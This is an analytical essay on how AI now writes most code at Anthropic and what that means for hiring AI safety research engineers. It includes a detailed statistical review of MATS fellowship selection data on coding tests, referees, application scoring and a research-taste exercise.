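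Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and wanted candidates to show what they could add when they had the same tools as at work. Others suggested passing only people who beat Claude by a wide margin. But people usually spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, and by then Claude has already made a lot of progress, so a candidate might do best by just letting Claude work.

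### Why the new test uses strange puzzles

Hume based the next idea on one of the job's trickier problems, rearranging a grid of data on a chip without making memory accesses delay one another. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by reorganising the whole calculation, which Hume hadn't thought of. Hume changed the problem to rule that out, but Claude still solved it when given longer to reason.

Engineers have struggled with this kind of problem on many types of chip, so Claude's training data probably contained many relevant solutions. Hume had worked out an answer from first principles, while Claude could draw on what Hume calls "a larger toolbox of experience". This affects how we read a CV, because one thing an experienced engineer brings to a team is a memory of tricks that worked before, and that memory is less valuable when a model has absorbed thousands of engineers' tricks.

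The version that Opus 4.5 finally failed looks much less like the job. Hume based it on Zachtronics programming games, in which players solve problems with a tiny and awkward set of instructions. In one game, each chip holds only about ten instructions, so players may have to use the program's current position to store information. Candidates solve several such puzzles with as few instructions as possible. They get no debugging tools, so they have to decide whether to build some or have an AI model build them. That takes a little judgment about where to spend time, but Hume has still chosen the problem and the measure of success.

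Using several independent puzzles may make the score less noisy than one long problem did. But puzzles with an invented instruction set resemble the job much less, which Hume regrets, so the evidence for work samples supports them less directly. They probably measure how well someone reasons about an unfamiliar system, which should also help in research engineering. They should also favour experienced applicants less, since very few people have done this kind of work professionally.

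The new test may not have lasted either. Hume published no scores for models after Opus 4.5, and models have become much better at similar work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a standard exercise in which each new model tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These gains depend on how inefficient the starting program is, but every model started with the same one. A safety team that copied Hume's puzzles today would first need to try them on a current model.

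### What a coding record shows now

AI now also does much of the coding at Anthropic. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public. According to an amended version of the filing, summarised in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

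An engineer who worked at a big technology company from 2020 to 2025 will have written most of their code by hand. Even at Anthropic, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code before February 2025. The engineer's record is therefore evidence of a skill that Anthropic now needs much less. Newer records are hard to judge by the amount of code, because an applicant who produced 100,000 lines in 2026 may be a superb engineer or may have accepted whatever a model wrote.

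This does not mean that engineers have become 45 times as productive. In the second quarter of 2026, when the increase was eightfold, Anthropic said that figure almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. An October 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog guessed that engineers whose AI tools wrote 90 percent of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

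METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied AI's effect on research at Anthropic over 11 weeks in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

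A large rise in code and a much smaller rise in progress is what we would expect if writing code is only part of the work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes the effect. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes S times faster, where

S = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose an experiment takes ten days, with six spent writing code and four spent deciding what to run and checking the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the experiment takes 4.6 days, so S is about 2.2. Without AI, hiring someone who codes twice as fast would save three of the ten days, or 30 percent. With AI, it would save 0.3 of the 4.6 days, or about 7 percent. Someone who decides and checks twice as fast would save two days in either case, which is 20 percent of the total without AI and 43 percent with it.

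Hume says performance engineers at Anthropic still have plenty to do, but their work now consists of hard debugging, designing systems, analysing performance, working out how to verify that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. Hume finds these skills difficult to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context.

This partly restores the value of a work record. A two-hour test can't show whether someone designs systems that still work two years later, but a former manager may know. An assessor reading the payments engineer's CV could therefore skip the list of programming languages and ask about the worst fault the engineer ever traced, a design they argued against, and how they checked that a change was safe. Strong answers would be good evidence of the parts of execution skill that are still scarce, and they depend much more on what the person did than on which company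 they worked for.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides some evidence that expertise still helps people who work through AI. It analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Subject knowledge is different from programming skill, though, so someone who understands how language models behave might direct Claude through a safety experiment better than a stronger engineer who doesn't.

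Debugging skill may not stay scarce for long. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines with very little explanation, and it found the setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken a person two or three days. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose from 26 percent to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged the results. Checking code looks like a safer skill to hire for. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, and it estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

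AI also does a growing share of Anthropic's research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced a measure of AI's share of the company's AI research and development. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from 1 percent in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90 percent, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. It didn't work fully autonomously on any of it. These figures cover the whole company, but AI carries out some safety research too. In a sample week in July, safety accounted for about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and 12 percent of the computing power used for research that AI carried out itself.

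One of Anthropic's own experiments, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, closely resembles the job of a research engineer on an alignment team. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and ran them.

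The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size production models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic thinks humans are, for now, better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. A fast programmer with no practice at any of these would have added little to that project, whether they had spent five years at Google or had just graduated.

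## Coding scores, industry references and mentor ratings at MATS

MATS has much of the data needed for a proper test, including applicants' scores, mentors' choices, ratings of participants and a record of their later publications. In May 2026, it compiled 31 analyses of how it had selected fellows for cohorts 6 to 10, to help it plan autumn admissions (MATS, 2026). But it has no variable for former employer, so we can't look up how former Google engineers or quants did. We have to use coding scores, software engineering scores and the kinds of referee that applicants listed as proxies.

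Cohort 10, which started in the summer of 2026, had 2,203 applicants, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. An AI model screened out about a tenth of them. Scores for research and technical skill then decided most of the 804 places in the final stage. The applicants who reached this stage applied to individual streams, each run by a mentor or a small team with its own research topic. Of these, 189 were ranked by at least one stream, meaning that it put them on its list of people to take, and 126 got offers. A ranking shows that a mentor wanted an applicant, but not that the applicant went on to do well.

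The analysis uses "I" but names no author. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* mentions work by "Sanyu", presumably Sanyu Rajakumar, whose staff profile, MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*, describes a programme manager who runs the application process. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* takes its scoring rules from a file called CLAUDE.md, which is where people keep standing instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. So Claude probably ran much of the analysis and wrote much of the text for somebody with access to MATS's data. That person could be Rajakumar, since an agent might well refer to its user by name.

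MATS's tables are more trustworthy than the commentary on them, which sometimes contradicts them. For instance, *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* says that finalists with the lowest application scores "essentially never get ranked", but in its table, streams ranked 19 percent of the lowest-scoring tenth and 30 percent of the third-lowest tenth.

### Coding scores and mentor ratings

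Applicants to cohorts 7 to 9 took the same commercial coding test. CodeSignal's *What are the Industry Coding Assessment ICA rules* describes it as a single project in four levels, with a 90-minute limit. Each level adds requirements, so candidates have to rework their earlier code without breaking it. The test needs no specialist knowledge and closely resembles ordinary software engineering, so a payments engineer should do well on it.

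MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission and with mentors' later ratings. The "paradox" is that the scores predicted who got in but not who did well:

| Cohort | Applicants tested | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows rated | Correlation with rating | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.709 | 57 | −0.106 | −0.36 to 0.16 |
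| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.703 | 70 | −0.184 | −0.40 to 0.05 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.783 | 71 | +0.022 | −0.21 to 0.25 |

Guessing would have given an AUC of 0.5. In these cohorts, reviewers could see the scores, so some probably used them directly. MATS also gave applicants who cheated on the test a score of zero, which may have raised the AUCs a little, because MATS would presumably have rejected most cheaters anyway.

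MATS doesn't give intervals for the correlations with ratings, so the ones above come from a standard approximation. It converts each correlation r to z = artanh(r), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For cohort 7, z is −0.106 with a standard error of 0.136. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to r gives an interval from −0.36 to 0.16. Each cohort's interval includes small positive correlations, and cohort 9's includes one large enough to be fairly useful. Combining all three cohorts gives a correlation of −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.05. So among the people MATS admitted, those with higher coding scores did not get noticeably better ratings.

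A hiring team cares about applicants, but MATS rated only fellows. The usual correction for range restriction needs u, the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of fellows' scores, which MATS hasn't published. *Correction of validity coefficients for direct restriction in range* (Sands, Alf and Abrahams, 1978) gives a method that uses the share admitted instead. If applicants' coding scores followed a bell curve and MATS had admitted the top 8 to 13 percent, u would be about 2.4. The upper limit for the three cohorts together would then rise from 0.05 to 0.13, and the upper limit for cohort 9 from 0.25 to 0.52.

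But MATS can't have selected on coding alone, or the AUCs would have been 1. If scores follow a bell curve, AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78 imply that scores varied only 6 to 13 percent less among the people admitted than among all applicants. That makes u about 1.1, so the upper limit for the three cohorts rises only from 0.05 to 0.06.

### How much the correction misses

A more serious problem is that good coders may have got in with weaker research skills, as in the example where performance was C + 2R. The simple formula can't correct for that. Hunter, Schmidt and Le, in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, explain that it usually corrects too little when an organisation selects people on something other than the test. An older correction handles selection on a third variable, but researchers rarely know enough about that variable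 to use it.

We can at least try some plausible values. Let the third variable be MATS's overall opinion of each applicant. Let a be its correlation with the coding score and b its correlation with the rating that the applicant would get as a fellow. Selection removes a share k of the variance in that opinion, about 0.83 when roughly a tenth of applicants get in. If r is the correlation among fellows, the correlation among all applicants is

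ρ = kab + r√((1 − ka²)(1 − kb²))

The AUCs imply that a is about 0.43 on average. Nobody knows b, so here are three guesses, using the combined correlation of −0.09 for r:

| Accuracy of MATS's overall opinion (b) | Estimated correlation of coding with ratings among applicants | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.29 |

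The better MATS is at choosing people, the more the data on those it chose understate the value of the coding test. If its overall judgement of applicants were about as accurate as a very good job interview (b = 0.5), the true correlation between coding scores and performance would be around 0.1, well below the 0.33 that personnel psychologists find for the average work sample. This comparison slightly understates the value of MATS's test, because the psychologists' figure is also corrected for random error in performance ratings and these estimates aren't.

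MATS therefore goes slightly too far when it treats the lack of correlation among fellows as strong evidence against using the test. The test could have kept out people who would have struggled to run an experiment at all, and mentors couldn't rate those people because they never became fellows. The lack of correlation is much stronger evidence against using small differences in coding scores to choose between two applicants who are both good enough to get in.

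### Which ratings coding scores failed to predict

Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with MATS's mission. Coding scores had correlations of −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04 with the research execution rating in the three cohorts, even though execution is where coding skill should help most. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that the four ratings mostly rise and fall together, so the execution rating is an imperfect measure of execution skill.

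Fellowships also last only about three months. An engineer's habit of writing maintainable code may help a team a lot over two years, but it won't help much on a short project. Mentors might also have provided engineering help or shared code, in which case fellows with weaker skills wouldn't have fallen far behind.

The correlations between coding scores and mission alignment are more surprising. MATS describes the correlations for individual ratings as small and inconsistent, but this one was negative all three times, at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. The combined correlation is −0.25, with an interval from −0.38 to −0.11, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Good coders might care less about AI safety on average. But the same pattern would also appear if MATS admitted weaker coders who were more committed and less committed applicants who coded well. MATS could test this by comparing coding scores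 with commitment among all its applicants.

### Two further checks on the coding test

Anthropic and OpenAI provided a useful cross-check in cohort 10. They run a joint stream called Megastream, which gives applicants a five-hour research engineering problem to do at home. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the results of 87 people with their earlier scores:

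| Earlier score | Correlation with take-home result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.36 |
| Coding test | 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.36 |
| Machine learning engineering | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 |
| Overall application score | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.26 |
| Mathematics | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.05 |

The two measures of general programming skill had the strongest correlations, which is encouraging for software engineers, but none of the correlations is clearly different from zero. All 87 people had already passed several rounds of selection, so the correlations among all applicants could be higher. The outcome is another test rather than research performance.

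In the same cohort, scores on MATS's own coding test predicted whether a stream would rank an empirical-track finalist, with an AUC of 0.61. When MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* added the coding score to the overall application score, the AUC rose by only 0.011, and the interval for that increase includes zero. A team that has already read an application carefully may therefore learn little from a coding test about whether mentors will want the applicant.

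MATS also let 14 people into the final stage because they scored in the top tenth on the coding test, although they had missed out under the normal rules. Streams ranked five of them. The fairer comparison is with all the empirical finalists, who had a similar average application score (2.46 out of 4, against 2.55 for the strong coders) and a 19 percent chance of being ranked by at least one stream. At that rate, five or more people in a group of 14 would be ranked about one time in ten by chance. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* calls the result a clear success because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had got through normally, but those people had an average application score of 0.06.

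MATS's analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. MATS's autumn 2026 programme page still lists coding assessments among the evaluations applicants may face, depending on the stream.

### Referees from industry

Applicants could name up to two referees, and an AI model sorted them by type. Someone who lists a manager at a technology company has probably worked in the industry, so having an industry referee is a rough proxy for an industry background. It misses many people, because an engineer with five years at Google might list a former professor and a safety researcher instead. It also groups people with ten-year careers together with people who did one internship. The categories include "AI/ML industry" and "other industry", and it's unclear which one a manager at Google would fall into. Most trading firms would probably count as other industry.

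MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* covers all applicants to cohort 10. The middle columns below show its figures for the share of applicants that at least one stream ranked. The last column shows the comparison group's share recalculated without the 412 people who had no referee on file, most of whom had probably dropped out or failed an earlier stage.

| Type of referee | Applicants with one | Ranked, with | Ranked, without | Ranked, without, among people with some referee |
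|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Academic, AI/ML | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| AI/ML industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% | 11.6% |

An AI/ML industry referee seems to help slightly, but the advantage disappears when we leave out people with no referee. The difference is then 0.2 points, and could easily be 3 or 4 points in either direction. Streams clearly chose fewer people with referees from other industries, a group that probably includes many ordinary software engineers. Those people may have had less research experience, or applied to tracks such as policy where mentors had less use for them, so we can't conclude that the type of referee made the difference.

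Having a referee who works in AI safety had the strongest association with being ranked. Mentors may know these referees and trust their judgment, and applicants who have one have usually done some safety work already. An industry record can still be useful evidence, but an engineer would probably improve their application more by spending a few months on a project with a safety researcher than by spending another year at a technology company.

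### Did fellows with industry referees do well?

Only cohort 9 has both mentor ratings and referee types. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* gives the averages for 86 fellows. The intervals are rough estimates that assume ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, based on MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, which reports that the middle half of cohort 9's ratings ran from 6.75 to 8.25 out of 10.

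| Type of referee | Fellows with one | Average rating, with | Average rating, without | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic, other science | 9 | 7.90 | 7.38 | +0.52 | −0.25 to 1.29 |
| AI safety organisation | 32 | 7.65 | 7.31 | +0.33 | −0.16 to 0.82 |
| Other industry | 5 | 7.15 | 7.46 | −0.31 | −1.31 to 0.69 |
| AI/ML industry | 21 | 7.19 | 7.52 | −0.33 | −0.88 to 0.22 |
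| Academic, AI/ML | 40 | 7.18 | 7.67 | −0.49 | −0.96 to −0.02 |

Fellows with an AI/ML industry referee did a little worse than the others, by about 0.3 standard deviations. There were only 21 of these fellows, so the true difference could be anywhere from a large disadvantage to a small advantage. MATS would need ratings for about 480 fellows, with the same share having industry referees, to have a good chance of detecting a gap of this size. It had between 76 and 106 rated fellows in each of cohorts 6 to 9. Only five fellows had referees from other industries, which is too few to draw any useful conclusion.

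It would also be odd to conclude that industry experience hurts, because the gap was even larger for fellows with academic AI/ML referees, and a research programme ought to value a letter from a machine learning professor. The interval around the academic gap only just excludes zero, and with seven types of referee there's about a 30 percent chance that at least one interval would exclude zero by luck.

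Selection could explain both gaps if mentors favored applicants who had worked or studied in machine learning and so held everyone else to a higher standard. Safety referees don't fit this pattern, since they helped applicants get in and those applicants still got somewhat better ratings. But reviewers seem to have picked up the same information elsewhere in the application. Among 59 fellows, human reviewers' scores explained 18.3 percent of the variation in ratings, and knowing who had a safety referee explained no more of it.

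### How much engineering counts in the application score

For cohort 10's empirical track, an AI model marked each application on five things. MATS combined the marks into one score:

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.175 × machine learning engineering + 0.105 × software engineering + 0.07 × mathematics + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance is 1 if someone's research experience directly matches the streams they chose, 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it is distant. Suppose each mark runs from 0 to 4, as the total does. The payments engineer might get 4 for software engineering, 3 for soft skills, 2 for mathematics, 1 for machine learning engineering and 1 for research skills in a distant area. The total would be about 1.5, and full marks for all the technical skills would raise it only to 2.15. The recent graduate with the small paper on lie detection might get 3 for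 research skills with a relevance of 1, 3 each for mathematics and soft skills, and 2 for each kind of engineering, for a total of 2.7. The average finalist scored about 2.5.

A quant researcher's score would depend heavily on how the model classified their research. A quant with 3 for research skills, 4 for mathematics, 3 for software engineering, 2 for machine learning engineering and 3 for soft skills would score 2.7 if forecasting markets counts as a neighbouring area but 2.3 if it counts as distant, even though their ability is the same.

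MATS chose these weights by judgment, so they are evidence of what it values rather than of what works. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* also calculated the weights that best predict which finalists streams ranked, using 480 people of whom streams ranked 65:

| Mark | MATS's weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills × relevance | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| Machine learning engineering | 0.175 | 0.000 |
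| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.148 |
| Mathematics | 0.070 | 0.234 |
| Soft skills | 0.150 | 0.047 |

Mentors seem to care most about research skills, and to care about general software engineering slightly more than MATS assumed. MATS replaced the fitted coefficient for machine learning engineering, which was negative, with zero. Taken literally, the negative coefficient means that between two finalists with the same other marks, streams slightly preferred the one with less machine learning engineering skill. The three kinds of technical skill overlap, so some of the value of one may have been counted under the others. The coefficient could also be negative by chance.

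The fitted weights don't improve predictions much either. They raise the AUC from 0.674 to 0.710, but MATS measured this on the same people it had used to fit the weights, which inflates the gain. Giving all five marks equal weight produces an AUC of 0.675. We therefore can't conclude much from the exact weights, except that fairly different weights on engineering sort the finalists about equally well.

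The score's AUC was 0.823 across all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, according to MATS, but 0.678 among the finalists. Selection itself produced much of the higher figure, because the score decided who reached the final stage and streams almost never had the chance to rank anyone else.

### Different research areas want different engineers

MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* repeats the exercise for three groups of streams: interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model; capability evaluations, which measure whether models can do dangerous things; and control and oversight, which looks for ways to supervise models that may not be trustworthy. The figures are logistic regression coefficients, and e raised to the power of a coefficient is the factor by which the odds of being ranked change when a mark is one standard deviation higher.

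| Mark | Interpretability | Capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills × relevance | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

A software engineering mark one standard deviation higher went with about 63 percent higher odds in control and oversight (e to the power of 0.49 is 1.63), but only 9 percent higher odds in interpretability. A higher mathematics mark went with more than triple the odds in interpretability and made little difference elsewhere. MATS says in its commentary that control and oversight mentors weighed mathematics "strongly negative", but the coefficient in its table is +0.15.

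These preferences make some sense. An experiment on supervising an untrustworthy model may need sandboxes, monitors and software that runs the model through long tasks, all of which a good software engineer can build. Interpretability work is often mostly linear algebra. On this evidence, the payments engineer should apply to control and oversight teams first, while a quant with a mathematics degree might do better in interpretability.

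The estimates are rough, though. Each regression used 325 to 335 people, and streams ranked only a small share of them, so the coefficients probably have standard errors of at least 0.2. The gap between 0.49 and 0.09 for software engineering could be due to chance, but the gap for mathematics is probably too large to be. Machine learning engineering had a positive coefficient in all three groups, which is another reason to doubt its overall weight of zero.

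Individual mentors disagreed more than these groups suggest. In MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, Roger Grosse's stream ranked eight applicants in an order that correlated at 0.88 with their application scores. The correlation was −0.60 for the eight applicants ranked by Arthur Conmy's stream. Extreme correlations are quite common in lists this short, but an applicant rejected by one mentor may still be a very good fit for another.

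### How much an application can predict

The evidence so far on the application score concerns who gets picked. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* examined performance by trying to predict mentors' ratings from coding scores, education and the number of skills each person had on record at each of three levels of expertise. For cohorts 8 and 9, it also used human reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety.

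The R-squared always goes up when a model has more predictors, even useless ones. With m random predictors and n people, it averages m/(n − 1). There were five predictors for cohort 7 and nine for the others, which gives the last column:

| Cohort | Fellows | R-squared | R-squared expected from useless predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

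MATS says that coding scores, education and skill counts together explain less than 25 percent of the variation in mentor ratings. The table shows 25 percent or more for two of the three cohorts, but the claim is about right once we allow for chance. In cohort 7, these measures predicted ratings no better than random numbers would have. They did clearly better than that in cohort 8, and might have in cohort 9.

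The human reviewers' scores probably account for most of the improvement. According to MATS, the four scores alone had an R-squared of 0.16 in cohort 8 and 0.18 in cohort 9. When an AI model sorted the skills on résumés into "familiar", "applied" and "expert" and counted them, the R-squared was 0.05 and 0.06, about what three predictors unrelated to the outcome would give. MATS says its full scoring system uses much more than these counts. Still, counting résumé skills, which is a fairly common way to screen engineers, seems close to useless.

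MATS highlights research independence as a trait that seemed meaningful in both cohorts. An industry record may be good evidence of independence or none at all, depending on how much the person chose their own work. People outside MATS don't have the reviewers' score, but a hiring team could assess any applicant's research independence itself.

### Predicting publications

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for predicting which fellows went on to publish at least one paper. In cohorts 8 and 9, the strongest predictor was the reviewers' score for publication record.

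These AUCs are less impressive than they look, because MATS tested the models on the same people it had used to build them. The cohort 8 model used nine predictors for only 21 people, 10 of whom had published, and a model with that many predictors and so few people can fit pure noise about as well. The interval for its AUC runs from 0.56 to 0.97. In cohort 9, 13 of the 87 fellows had published, but they had only had about six months to do it, so the model may have been identifying people who publish quickly.

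Measuring success by publications also favors people with academic backgrounds. An engineer who spends a year building evaluation software that six colleagues use for their papers may be an author on only one of those papers, or none. A safety team hiring for that job can learn little from a publication record.

The measures of success also correlate only weakly with one another. Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers score it. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, those scores correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7 to 9, and with publishing at between −0.04 and 0.08. Writing a good plan, impressing a mentor and publishing a paper may be quite different abilities, or the scores may be mostly noise. An industry record could predict one measure of success and not the others, so MATS would need to decide which kind of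 success it cares about before adding former employers to its data.

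## Tests that score research judgment separately

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS tried directly testing research taste, which its coding scores and referee data don't measure. If such a test works, a hiring team could use it to check whether an engineer with five years at Google has good research judgment, instead of guessing from a CV.

### MATS's research-taste exercise

In the exercise, known as the nanobot scenario, applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. It had two parts and produced a score and a grade. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the results of 393 empirical-track finalists with mentors' choices:

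| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Cheated | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The taste score predicted whether streams would rank an applicant, with an AUC of 0.634. The application score had an AUC of 0.624 for the same applicants, so the two scores predicted ranking about equally well.

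That comparison is biased in favour of the taste test. MATS had already used the application score, but not the taste score, to choose the finalists, which left less variation in their application scores. The streams that asked for the test presumably also saw the results, and may have ranked some people because of them.

The cheaters, by contrast, lowered the AUC, because they had misused AI tools and scored as well as applicants with the top grade, but streams rarely ranked them. Using the grades alone, the AUC is 0.63 without the cheaters and 0.60 if we count them in the top grade. The test's AUC for honest applicants is therefore probably slightly higher than 0.634. The cheaters' scores also suggest that a taste test done at home has the same weakness as Anthropic's take-home coding test.

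Not every finalist took the exercise, because streams decided whether to use it and applicants chose their streams. Those who took it had an average application score of 2.68, compared with 2.25 for the rest, and streams ranked 26 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of the rest. MATS thinks this makes the exercise's AUC look too high. It could just as easily make it look too low, since a narrower group is usually harder to sort. The application score's AUC was 0.678 among all the finalists.

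Taste scores and application scores correlated at only 0.03, with an approximate interval from −0.07 to 0.13. Range restriction can't explain much of this low correlation. Even if choosing finalists had halved the spread of application scores, the corrected correlation would be only 0.06.

The application score mixes technical skill with research skills, which carry half the weight, so we can't conclude from its lack of relationship with the taste score that taste and execution skill are unrelated. If taste rose with research skills but fell with technical skill, the two effects could cancel out. The result is still rather strange, given how much research skills count toward the application score. A research record may be a poor measure of judgment, because supervisors often choose the question. Or evaluating one invented scenario may have little to do with doing research.

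The taste score seems to contain information that the application score lacks. When MATS combined the two, the AUC rose from 0.624 to 0.669, although the interval for the increase just includes zero. This is close to the 0.68 or so that two unrelated predictors of this strength should reach together. The first part of the exercise added as much as the whole, and MATS recommended cutting the exercise to one part.

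These findings show only which applicants mentors wanted. Mentors hadn't rated the fellows when MATS did the analysis in May 2026, so MATS couldn't check whether those with high taste scores did better research. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS gives empirical applicants one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical implementation before they choose streams. Comparing those two scores would be a much better test of whether taste and execution are correlated.

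### Why later ratings may not separate taste from execution

Mentors rate research execution and three other qualities but not taste, so their ratings can't provide a direct check on the test of research taste.

The four ratings also largely measure one thing. MATS used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation among fellows. A single combination, with roughly equal weight on all four ratings, accounted for 62, 60, 66 and 69 percent of the variance in cohorts 6 to 9. With four unrelated ratings, it would have been about 25 percent. If every pair of ratings has the same correlation c, the share is

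(1 + 3c) / 4

so shares of 60 to 69 percent imply correlations of about 0.47 to 0.59.

MATS attributes this to the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of someone affects every specific rating. A mentor impressed by a fellow's fast, clean experiments may also give the fellow generous marks for knowledge of AI safety.

The halo effect, where a mentor's view of one skill affects their rating of another, makes it harder to tell what a test predicts. Suppose execution and taste are unrelated, and a coding test correlates at 0.40 with true execution skill and at 0 with true taste. Mentors rate both, but each rating is three-quarters the intended skill and one-quarter the other. The two ratings then correlate at 0.6. The coding test correlates at 0.38 with the execution rating and 0.13 with the taste rating, so it seems to predict taste a little even though it doesn't. If mentors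 based both ratings only on an overall impression that weighted the two skills equally, the coding test would correlate at 0.28 with each. A team could then conclude that coding skill predicts taste as well as it predicts execution.

A single large factor doesn't prove that the ratings are biased, though, because some people may be good at most parts of research. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008) reviewed research on performance ratings from several sources, such as managers and coworkers, and argued that the patterns specific to each source can reflect different views of someone's performance, not just halo.

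MATS could test whether mentors' separate ratings measure different things by looking at fellows who have ratings from more than one mentor. If one mentor's execution rating predicts a second mentor's execution rating better than it predicts the second mentor's other ratings, then mentors are picking up something specific to execution. If it predicts them all equally well, the separate ratings add little.

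The ratings also have more structure than MATS suggests in its commentary. It puts the second component at roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but its table gives 21 to 23 percent in every cohort. This component might separate technical ability from knowledge of and commitment to AI safety, but it can't separate execution from taste if nobody rated taste.

Many mentors also see little of how a fellow would choose a research question. According to MATS, one summer 2026 stream assigned the project direction, and another offered fellows several projects to choose from by default. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability mentor, wrote that it was somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute fast from scratch. A mentor with that view has good reason to pick a strong engineer and supply most of the research judgment. The engineer could then get an excellent rating without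 making a major research decision.

### METR's three skills

METR's job advertisements divide the work more finely than mentors' ratings do. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* describes three skills:

- Research science includes knowing the literature, noticing subtle but important flaws in a method, and turning a confusing question into something useful.
- Research execution includes working fast and knowing how machine learning projects tend to succeed or fail.
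- Software engineering includes balancing quick prototypes against code that will last.

Research science is the closest of these three to research taste. METR says applicants might not have all three, and it doesn't expect software engineering to be a large part of the job for narrowly focused researchers.

Even so, the boundaries are blurry. An older METR advertisement, *ML Research Engineer/Scientist*, separates research direction from research execution, but it includes in execution knowing how promising different approaches are, which is a judgment about what is worth doing.

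METR asks for more research taste in some jobs than in others. When METR posted *Member of Technical Staff* in March 2026, it was hiring mainly for a stream that runs evaluations and needs execution and engineering much more than research science. The *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* job requires strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail. Research taste is only a "nice to have", which METR describes as good intuitions about which plots are informative and which analyses are worth running.

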